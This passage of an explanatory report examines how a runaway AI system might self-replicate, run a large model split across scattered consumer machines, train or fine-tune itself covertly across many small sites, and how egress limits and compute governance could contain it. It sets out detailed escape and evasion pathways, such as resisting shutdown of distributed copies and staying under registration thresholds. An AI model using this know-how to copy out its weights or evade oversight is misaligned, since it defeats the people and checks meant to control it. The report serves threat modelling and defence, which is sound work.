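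This was a separate experiment from the four-country run. Small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could carry out many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, and did not reliably complete the whole process. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models did complete it, though in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

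Spreading this way would be slower, with a doubling time of days by Zhou and Freeman's estimate. The main reason is probably that the agent has to do all its planning on cheap processors, which run even a small model slowly. The transfer is probably a smaller factor. At four bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second could send in half an hour. Defenders would have days to respond to each doubling, but they would have to find copies in household devices that no security team watches.

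## Petals: running one model on scattered computers

A shortage of large GPUs would matter less if a runaway system could divide one big model among many ordinary computers. Engineers have built several systems that split models this way since 2022. Sceptics say the method cannot work over the internet because the computers would have to exchange too much data, but measurements from these systems suggest that data volume is a minor problem while a model is generating text. Delay is a serious problem, although programmers had found ways around much of it by 2026.

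### One token at a time

A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes software that gives each volunteer's computer a few consecutive layers. Its test model was BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes of memory, enough to fill 44 graphics cards with 8 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in one byte reduced this to 22 cards and hardly affected accuracy.

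To write a token, the user's computer converts the latest piece of text into a list of numbers and sends it to the machine with the first layers. That machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next machine. The last machine sends its output back to the user's computer, which picks the token. The user's computer can't start on the next token until then, because each token depends on the one before.

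Each machine stores its own work on earlier tokens, so the machines only have to send each other the numbers for the newest token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives the size as 24 kilobytes for a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A 100-megabit link carries that in 2 milliseconds.

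The delay between machines adds much more:

time per token ≈ number of machines × one-way delay + computing time

If the machines form a ring, with the last sending its result to the first, there are as many hops as machines. Ten machines 50 milliseconds apart therefore spend half a second per token on the network, so 1,000 tokens would take 8 minutes and 20 seconds even if the GPUs needed no time. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), from Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for distributed AI, applies the same formula to two machines 100 milliseconds apart, which can never exceed 5 tokens per second, whatever GPUs they have.

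Data centres often split each layer among several GPUs, which would be far too slow over the internet. The GPUs have to exchange results within every layer, so a model with 78 layers would need at least 78 exchanges per token. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take at least 3.9 seconds.

### Speeds under different delays

Borzunov and colleagues measured Petals on networks where they could set the bandwidth and round-trip time. The table gives tokens per second for a single user.

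| Model and machines | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), 3 machines | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, 3 machines | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| BLOOM, 12 simulated machines | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

A tenfold cut in bandwidth made almost no difference. The longer round trip added 0.2 seconds per token with three machines, as expected from four hops of 50 milliseconds each (the user's separate computer adds the fourth hop). With twelve machines it added 0.95 seconds, more than the 0.65 expected from thirteen hops, so the formula somewhat underestimates the delay for long chains.

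The researchers also ran BLOOM on 14 computers in Europe and North America, some personal and some in university labs. This network generated 0.83 tokens per second, compared with 2.46 for three powerful GPUs in one server. Part of that gap came from the network's slower GPUs. Someone with only one GPU could instead keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them onto the GPU as needed, but the researchers calculated that this could not exceed 0.18 tokens per second.

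Bandwidth matters more when the model processes a prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the machines can process them together, but they have to send the results for all of them. When Borzunov and colleagues ran large batches of text through the twelve simulated machines, the tenfold cut in bandwidth lowered the speed from 180 to 66 tokens per second. At 24 kilobytes per token, an agent that reads 100,000 tokens of files and web pages would send about 2.4 gigabytes over each link, which takes more than three minutes at 100 megabits per second.

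### From 2 tokens per second to 30

In June 2026, a developer known as leyten, in *Shard*, ran GLM-5.2 on machines scattered over six US states. This open-weight model has 744 billion parameters, four times as many as BLOOM. Six machines with one workstation GPU each held 13 layers apiece, and a seventh coordinated them. Round trips between machines took 22 to 75 milliseconds. The developer published the speed after each improvement:

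| Change | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Starting point: one token per trip | 1.87 |
| A small model guesses several tokens ahead | 1.99 |
| The last machine replies directly to the coordinator | 2.94 |
| New guesses leave before earlier ones return | 16.6 |
| The small model runs 3.8 times as fast | about 30 |

The starting speed works out at 535 milliseconds per token, close to the example with ten machines.

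The guessing method is called speculative decoding. A small model on the coordinator drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip, because checking a token requires only the text before it, which the draft supplies. The coordinator keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and replaces the mistake with the large model's choice, so the text is what the large model would have written alone. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites speed-ups of two to three times from earlier work on the method.

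Drafting alone barely helped Shard, probably because the small model needed 50 milliseconds per token and the results had to return through every machine. The large gain came when the coordinator stopped waiting for those results. It kept drafting, assuming its earlier guesses were right, and sent each new group of guesses while previous groups were still on their way. The network then accounted for only about 5% of the running time, and the small model became the bottleneck.

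Other people have timed the same model on machines in one place. *Running GLM-5.2 5× faster than vLLM* (2026) reports about 480 tokens per second on a rented server with eight GPUs, roughly five times the speed of vLLM, a common program for running models. A hobbyist reports 27 tokens per second on four desktop machines in the forum post *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark*. These tests used different compressed versions of the weights, so the comparison is approximate.

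| Where GLM-5.2 ran | Tokens per second | Time for 1,000 tokens | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server, fastest software | 480 | 2 s | 3.5 min |
| One eight-GPU server, vLLM | about 96 | 10 s | 17 min |
| Six US states, all improvements | about 30 | 33 s | 56 min |
| Four desktop machines side by side | 27 | 37 s | 62 min |
| Six US states, one token per trip | 1.87 | 9 min | 15 h |

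If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to break into a computer, a model running on computers scattered across the United States could do it in about an hour. That is 16 times as long as on the fastest server, but most intrusions go unnoticed for days. In 2026, a large model can therefore run usefully over the internet within the United States. The old claim that it cannot may still be partly right for a network that spans several continents or has dozens of machines.

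### More output, or a faster chain of reasoning

The easiest way to get more output from scattered machines is to send them many requests at once. A GPU generating a single text spends most of its time reading weights from memory. It can use the same weights for several texts in one pass, which takes little extra time. Borzunov and colleagues raised BLOOM's output on one server with eight GPUs from 4 tokens per second for one text to 101 for 32 texts.

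In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model across three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. With 32 requests at once, the model generated 108 tokens per second in total, but only 3.4 per request. This would suit a runaway system that attacks many targets in parallel, but not one working on a single difficult problem, where each step of the reasoning depends on the previous one.

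Using fewer, larger machines helps with both, since each machine removed from the chain saves a hop. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler for GPUs in separate data centres that uses as few machines per copy of the model as possible and keeps each copy within one region. Placement also affected Shard's speed. When its developer ran a smaller model, gpt-oss-120B, on three consumer GPUs in different states, the coordinator was at first on the other side of the country. Moving it closer shortened the trip around the ring from 174 to 102 milliseconds and raised the speed from 29 to about 40 tokens per second.

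Drafting speeds up a single chain of reasoning, but only as far as the small model can predict the large one. After a wrong guess, the coordinator has to discard everything it sent after the mistake and restart from the corrected token, which arrives only at the end of a full trip. With a 102-millisecond trip, the limit is 49 tokens per second if every fifth token is wrong and 20 if every second token is. Hard reasoning with many steps that the small model can't predict could therefore run well below Shard's published speeds.

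Drafting also uses bandwidth, because the machines have to send each other the guesses. In Chen and colleagues' test with 32 requests, drafting raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens per second over very fast links, but lowered it from 95 to 75 over links of 250 megabits per second.

Drafting also speeds up models on concentrated hardware. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, used it in a data centre to speed up the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 from 113 to 423 tokens per second. Better drafting will therefore not necessarily close the speed gap between scattered and concentrated machines.

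### Switching off some of the machines

A model split across a chain of ten computers would stop if any one of them did, so Petals lets several machines hold the same layers. The user's computer also keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine, so that if one fails, its replacement can reconstruct the lost work.

Borzunov and colleagues tested the recovery method on a small version of BLOOM by making random transfers fail. When one transfer in 100 failed, Petals slowed from 11.4 to 3.4 tokens per second. A simpler system that restarted the text after every failure slowed from 17.1 to 0.18. Defenders who switched off a few machines would therefore only slow a network with enough spares. To stop it, they would have to remove every copy of at least one part of the model. But spares require extra GPUs, and Shard's developer still lists fault tolerance as future work.

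### When a runaway system would need this

Many people run models at about 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, usually with a modest loss of quality. At that size, most capable open-weight models fit in one place:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | one consumer GPU |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 61 GB | one 80 GB data-centre GPU |
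| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | one server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | two servers with eight B200 GPUs each |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on, and long tasks need more. The smallest model in the table is already useful to an attacker, since it copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment. *Qwen 3.6 27B Dense on a 5060 Ti* reports that it runs at 31 tokens per second on a single consumer card, at about 3 bits per parameter. An agent using this model would gain nothing from spreading it over several machines.

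Umans, a company that runs AI models for customers, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it needed at least two eight-GPU servers to run Kimi K3. An agent that could reach only consumer cards with 24 gigabytes of memory would need at least 59 of them. With a 50-millisecond delay between machines and no drafting, each token would take about 3 seconds and 1,000 tokens about 49 minutes. An agent that had stolen the weights of a very large commercial model could face the same problem.

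Even then, the agent could instead leave the large model on one server and have distant copies of itself send prompts to it, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. This takes one round trip per request, whereas a scattered model needs a trip through every machine for each token or group of guessed tokens. The agent could also read the weights from disk as it needs them. Willison (2026) describes someone running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. This is possible because the model uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, but slow disk reads make it generate text slowly.

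Scattering a model makes most sense for a system that can take over many small GPUs but cannot get, or cannot safely use, a large server. The system would reason more slowly, and its machines would have to exchange data constantly. Each machine also has to know the address of the next one, so investigators who captured one could trace others. Unlike a full copy, a scattered model also stops generating text once defenders cut the links between its parts.

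## Training one model across distant data centres

Petals and its successors run a finished model on scattered machines. Training, which changes the model's weights, takes far more computation. Several proposals for regulating AI assume that serious training needs a large data centre, which inspectors can find and shut down. That would be wrong if a runaway system could train a better version of itself across many small sites. Slow network links once ruled this out. By 2026, new training methods had removed most of that obstacle, and getting enough chips had become the harder problem.

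### Why chips usually train side by side

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change. Each group must wait for the average before starting the next step, and a gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

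Training a large model over home internet connections would be impractically slow. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in about 235,000 steps. At 60 megabits per second, exchanging data would take about eight days per step, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Almost all of that time is due to limited bandwidth, since adding a 200-millisecond round trip to every step would lengthen the run by only 13 hours.

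Delay matters far more when developers split each layer among several chips, a method called tensor parallelism. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives a limit on the size of a model trained this way:

N ≤ (t × B) ÷ (80 × L × d)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *t* the training time, *B* the number of tokens per batch, *L* the number of layers and *d* the delay per exchange. The 80 is four exchanges per layer times 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. With three months of training, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters.

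With a delay of 90 milliseconds, a typical long-distance round trip, the limit would fall to 40 billion parameters, which is small for a leading model. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism only among neighbouring chips. Between distant sites they can use data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per step.

### DiLoCo: many local steps, one averaged update

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a way to make even those exchanges rare. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method has five stages:

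1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights.
5. Every site loads the updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

If θ stands for the shared weights and θᵢ for the weights at site *i* after its local steps, the averaged difference for *k* sites is

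Δ = (1 ÷ k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ)

Simply subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets better results by adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates so that changes in a consistent direction build up.

Each exchange is as large as before, but exchanges happen *H* times less often. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

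Those models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and eight sites is few. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss grows as more sites join. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

### Training while the update travels

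The original method still required every site to stop and send a complete update at the same time. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the sites send a few layers at a time, continue training while the data is in transit, and reduce each number in the update to 4 bits.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens of text, this cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Training over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take an estimated 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training and 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. The two methods produced about equally good models.

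Sites that keep training while updates are in transit can also tolerate delay. An update can take a whole training step to arrive, which is several seconds in large runs, without leaving any chips idle. In a test on a smaller model, updates that arrived up to ten steps late increased the prediction error by less than 0.2%.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind published a version that also copes with broken or slow machines. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into independent groups called learners. A central program collects updates from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends back the result. No learner waits for another. DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives these results:

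| | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centres (simulated) | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s |
| Useful work despite frequent hardware failures (simulated) | 27% | 88% |
| Average accuracy on tests | 64.4% | 64.1% |

The bandwidth figures are for training a model with 5 billion parameters on chips that spend 95% of their time computing. Ordinary training can do better than the 27%, since a version that drops failed chips and continues with the rest achieves 58%, according to the paper.

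DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training between the same places, but the paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company would normally reserve more bandwidth for a large run. The four-region run was also about as fast as Decoupled DiLoCo in a single data centre, which is a more useful comparison.

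The same tolerance for failures would make such a run hard to interrupt. If defenders shut down one of eight sites, the other seven would keep training, and the lost site could later rejoin by copying the current weights from another. Shutting down the central program would do more damage, since the learners would no longer share updates. But the program runs on ordinary processors, so an operator could probably restart it elsewhere from a saved copy.

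### Covenant-72B: a real run over ordinary connections

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with volunteers, who could join or leave at any time and earned rewards for useful work. Unlike DeepMind, the project did not control all the machines or have good links between them. On average, about 17 participants contributed to a round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

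The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, between exchanges. To shrink the updates, the software divided them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, which made an update 146 times smaller than one with 32 bits per number. The software saved whatever it left out and added it to the next update.

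Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. They also report that uploads were limited to 110 megabits per second and downloads to 500. These figures are hard to reconcile. At those speeds, uploading one update, which is about 2 gigabytes with the stated compression, would take 2.4 minutes, and downloading 19 others would take another 10 minutes. Perhaps some links were faster, or some of the transfer happened during training. If the limits did apply throughout, the GPUs would have been computing about 60% of the time, which would have made the run slower but still possible.

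The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice as much training text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Volunteers with ordinary connections therefore matched a good open model from 2023 about three years after its release.

The run was also easy to find and interrupt. Its participants registered on a public blockchain, and all the updates passed through storage at one company, Cloudflare.

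### What a hidden run would cost

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much training a developer could do in secret. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He assumes that a government requires owners to register any site with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU. In this scenario, the developer keeps every site within that limit, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay, and trains for up to two years.

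The simulator multiplies the computation the chips perform by an efficiency factor, η, to find how much a single cluster would need for the same result:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **η_H** is the loss from making many local steps between exchanges. Rahman models it as 1 − α × log₁₀(*H*). For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps give 0.91.
- **η_comp** is the loss from compressing updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
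- **η_rep** is the loss from averaging copies that have learned different things. Two copies may each find a good solution while the average of their weights is worse than either. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and usually matters most.
- **η_act** applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to send each other compressed intermediate results.

Another factor, χ, accounts for models that are too small for the amount of training they receive. Small sites have limited memory, so a developer with many of them may train a small model on far more text than is efficient.

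Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The table shows the cheapest hardware that reaches each target in the simulator after applying η. The fifth column also applies χ to give the size of an efficient single-cluster run that would produce an equally good model.

| Target (operations) | Sites | Chips | η | Equally good efficient run | Hardware cost |
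|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

These targets matter legally. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law does so above 10^26. A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban training above 10^24.

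Small hidden runs look alarmingly cheap, but the largest ones are poor value. A 10^26 run costs 124 times as much as a 10^25 run, but the resulting model is only as good as one trained efficiently with about three times as much computation. The 10^26 run would cross California's threshold, yet a single well-planned cluster could produce an equally good model with about a fifth of the computation. Rahman thinks χ penalises moderately overtrained models too heavily, since companies often make them on purpose because small models are cheaper to run. But the model in the 10^26 run gets 51 times the efficient amount of text for its size.

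### Why delay drops out and bandwidth does not

The 10^25 run trains a model with 160 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a full update is 2.56 trillion bits, and compressing it 150 times leaves about 17 billion. At 100 megabits per second,

time ≈ 0.1 s + 17 billion ÷ 100 million per second ≈ 171 s

Network delay is less than a thousandth of the total time. Covenant-72B's compression ratio is relative to 32 bits per number, so its actual method would take about 350 seconds, making the delay an even smaller share. Unlike in scattered inference, moving all 34 sites into one city would save almost no time.

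Bandwidth has a large effect on the price. Rahman gives the cheapest hardware for reaching 10^25 operations at different connection speeds:

| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |

At 10 megabits per second, the run costs 91 times as much as at 100. Part of the increase comes from a change in the cheapest design, which now uses a larger model and splits each copy across two sites. The larger model is also better than the one trained at 30 megabits per second, a gain equivalent to making training about 50% more efficient. Even so, a strict enough limit on bandwidth would make the run too expensive for nearly everyone.

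Governments would struggle to impose a cap on connection speeds. A site with 16 large GPUs costs around $900,000, so its owner can easily afford a fast connection. The sites could also be in residential areas, where officials could not check every customer, so a cap would have to cover households. Home uploads already average 57 megabits per second in the United States and 47 in China. Rahman thinks a cap could work against private groups but not against states, and rejects it because it would place an extreme burden on everyone else.

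Monitoring internet traffic looks even less promising, because the data would be encrypted, the runs need less than 40 megabits per second, and the sites could vary their timing to avoid a recognisable pattern. Rahman prefers a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on the memory as well as the computing power of unregistered sites. The memory limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly half.

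### From 20 participants to thousands of sites

No one has tested the larger simulated runs in practice. Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The simulated run of 10^25 operations is 21 times as large, and the one of 10^26 operations is more than 200 times as large. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies.

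Epoch AI's estimate is a rough check on Rahman's. Epoch's rule implies that training across 34 sites would need about twice the computation of a single cluster, while Rahman's η of 0.37 implies 2.7 times. The two figures are reasonably close, although both rely on much the same early experiments.

Estimates for thousands of sites are much less reliable. Rahman calculates that a more pessimistic value for η_act could halve the useful computation from 2,000 sites when eight of them share each copy of the model. Rahman also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good text and avoid discovery for up to two years. But training methods may improve, and Rahman raised the assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant-72B. The conclusion that somebody could secretly exceed 10^24 operations is fairly well supported, but the $3.8 billion cost estimate for 10^26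 is little more than a guess.

### Ten gigawatts on private fibre

A large company that trains openly can buy enough bandwidth to avoid most of these losses. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run using 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The plan would place 23 data centres near existing gas plants in the eastern half of the country and join them with 4,800 km of fibre.

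The design uses ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients at every step. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so the links between neighbouring sites need 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. At that capacity, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, only 24 of them propagation delay, while processing a batch takes about 5 seconds. At worst, distance would add five days to a 100-day run.

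Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can find enough power, because a scattered network has more parts that can fail and needs permits in many places. Future training methods might also require faster communication than long links allow.

Data movement limits training even on a single campus. Epoch AI's analysis found that beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations in three months, chips in one cluster would spend too much time moving data to work efficiently. Beyond 2 × 10^31, delays of a few microseconds between neighbouring chips would make the run impossible with standard methods. Larger batches would relax both limits because they reduce the number of steps. The 10-gigawatt design, which uses 5 × 10^28 operations, relies on batches of 1.1 billion tokens instead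 of 4 million. For the largest runs, the delay inside a building may therefore become a more basic constraint than the distance between buildings.

A company could hardly hide a project like this. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models. Governments can track their chip purchases, and laying so much fibre involves visible construction work.

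### Volunteer networks and runaway systems

Projects that train over the public internet find it harder to get chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models. Their computation had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

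Epoch AI concludes that projects training models over the internet could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to catch up with the largest training runs this decade. It expects the supply of chips to limit them more than bandwidth will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27.

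A runaway system would be worse off than a company or a volunteer project, because it would have to rent or steal its chips without attracting attention. Rahman's 10^25 run needs 544 large GPUs for two years. Even at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, renting them would cost $10 million to $19 million. Stolen GPUs would have to run at full capacity for months without their owners noticing. To finish within the 14 days that a typical intruder goes undetected, the system would need at least 1,800 sites and nearly 29,000 GPUs, before counting the extra losses from using so many sites.

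Adjusting an existing model is far more realistic than training a new one. Turning the finished Covenant-72B into a chatbot took 14.8 billion tokens of further training, about 1% of the original amount. One server with eight GPUs, running at the speed of a single participant in the main run, would take roughly 17 days to do this. An agent with an open-weight model and one such server could do it without links between sites, so neither distance nor a bandwidth cap would stop it.

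Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also suits scattered machines. Most of the work is generating attempts, which separate computers can do with slightly outdated weights. Epoch AI describes a run, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 machines this way. A runaway system could use the method to improve at hacking, for example, where a program can check whether an attack worked. Its machines would still need occasional copies of the new weights, but they could send back their attempts as text, which takes very little bandwidth.

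## Limiting outgoing data to keep model weights in place

The owner of a data centre can also restrict bandwidth deliberately with an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a site or server in a given time. Such caps interest AI companies because the files they most want to protect, the weights of their best models, are vastly larger than the text they send to customers. A low enough cap would keep the weights in while still letting answers out, even if a thief or a runaway system had taken over the computers behind it.

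### Greenblatt's proposal

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a company could protect model weights by limiting how much data leaves its network. Most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, fit in files small enough to be sent out unnoticed, but weights are too large. This could work even if the company didn't recognise the theft or know how the attacker got in. It would only have to count the bytes on its outgoing links and stop transfers at the limit, which is much simpler than securing every computer inside.

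The strongest form of the proposal would prevent the weights from ever leaving over the network, rather than only slow their exit. This would be possible if everything a model writes for customers during its working life takes up less space than its weights. The company could then limit the total data sent out over the model's lifetime to less than the size of the weights. Greenblatt's example was a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token could be compressed to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

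Greenblatt estimated that limiting outgoing data had about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing all theft except by physical break-in, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

### Days to leave

A looser cap only slows the theft. The time it gains is

days to leave = weight size ÷ (daily cap × share of traffic the thief controls)

If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and outgoing data is capped at 100 gigabytes per day, a thief who controls all the outgoing traffic needs 10 days to steal them. A thief who controls 1% of the traffic needs 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Without a cap, a link of 10 gigabits per second could carry the weights in about 13 minutes.

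A thief who used all the outgoing traffic could steal the weights in ten days, less than the two weeks that a typical intruder goes unnoticed. But the thief would have to replace every customer's answer with stolen data, and customers would complain almost at once. A thief who used 1% of the traffic would need about 1,000 days, eight times as long as the median espionage intrusion goes undetected.

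The cap also has to leave room for busy periods, and a thief can use that room without disturbing customers. If ordinary traffic averages 60 gigabytes a day under a 100-gigabyte cap, a thief could use the spare 40 gigabytes to send the weights out in 25 days. An alarm for traffic that stays near the cap day after day would make this much riskier.

A limit on each server does little by itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Similarly, ten data centres that hold the same model, each capped at 100 gigabytes a day, could together lose a terabyte in a day. Keeping copies of a model at more sites therefore makes its weights harder to protect, however far apart the sites are.

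### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new security measures, many of which follow established practice.

To set the limits, Anthropic's engineers first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic says this has already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It says its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. It expects to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also sees the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case those become necessary.

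Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes limits on the rate of data transfer out of sensitive environments. They are meant to make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest aim than containment. The description gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days it would delay a theft.

Anthropic designed its security programme to stop most non-state attackers, but does not claim that it can stop either the most capable state hackers or insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. A model that Anthropic's engineers use for much of their work is somewhat like such an insider. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could copy its own weights out, it rated the extra security around them as a "weak" mitigating factor. It relied more on monitoring the model's work, on finding no sign of hidden goals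 that would lead to an escape, and on its judgement that an escaped copy could do limited damage.

Opus 4.6 was also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says such partners must have security equivalent to its own, but the examples it listed in 2025 do not include limits on outgoing data.

### When a day's text is as large as the weights

A company cannot set the cap below what its customers need. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1-terabyte model at a provider that sends out about 1 terabyte a day. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let a thief with full control take the weights in a day. Pictures and video make the problem worse, since a 1.5-megabyte image takes up as much space as 250,000 words of plain text.

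Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this. All of them use a weaker model, which could be public, on both sides of the cap.

The first method reproduces the text exactly. The weaker model predicts each token, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token with predicted probability *p* takes about −log₂(*p*) bits, so a token with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 10. On real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its size when stored as token numbers, which take up about half as much space as plain text. Versions adapted to particular topics, such as code or fiction, reduced it to 9%.

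The second method has the large model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, the rewriting reduced the compressed size from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original, or to 3.4% when the researchers chose the most compressible of ten rewrites. Choosing the most compressible rewrite changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether people found the shorter answers as clear as the originals.

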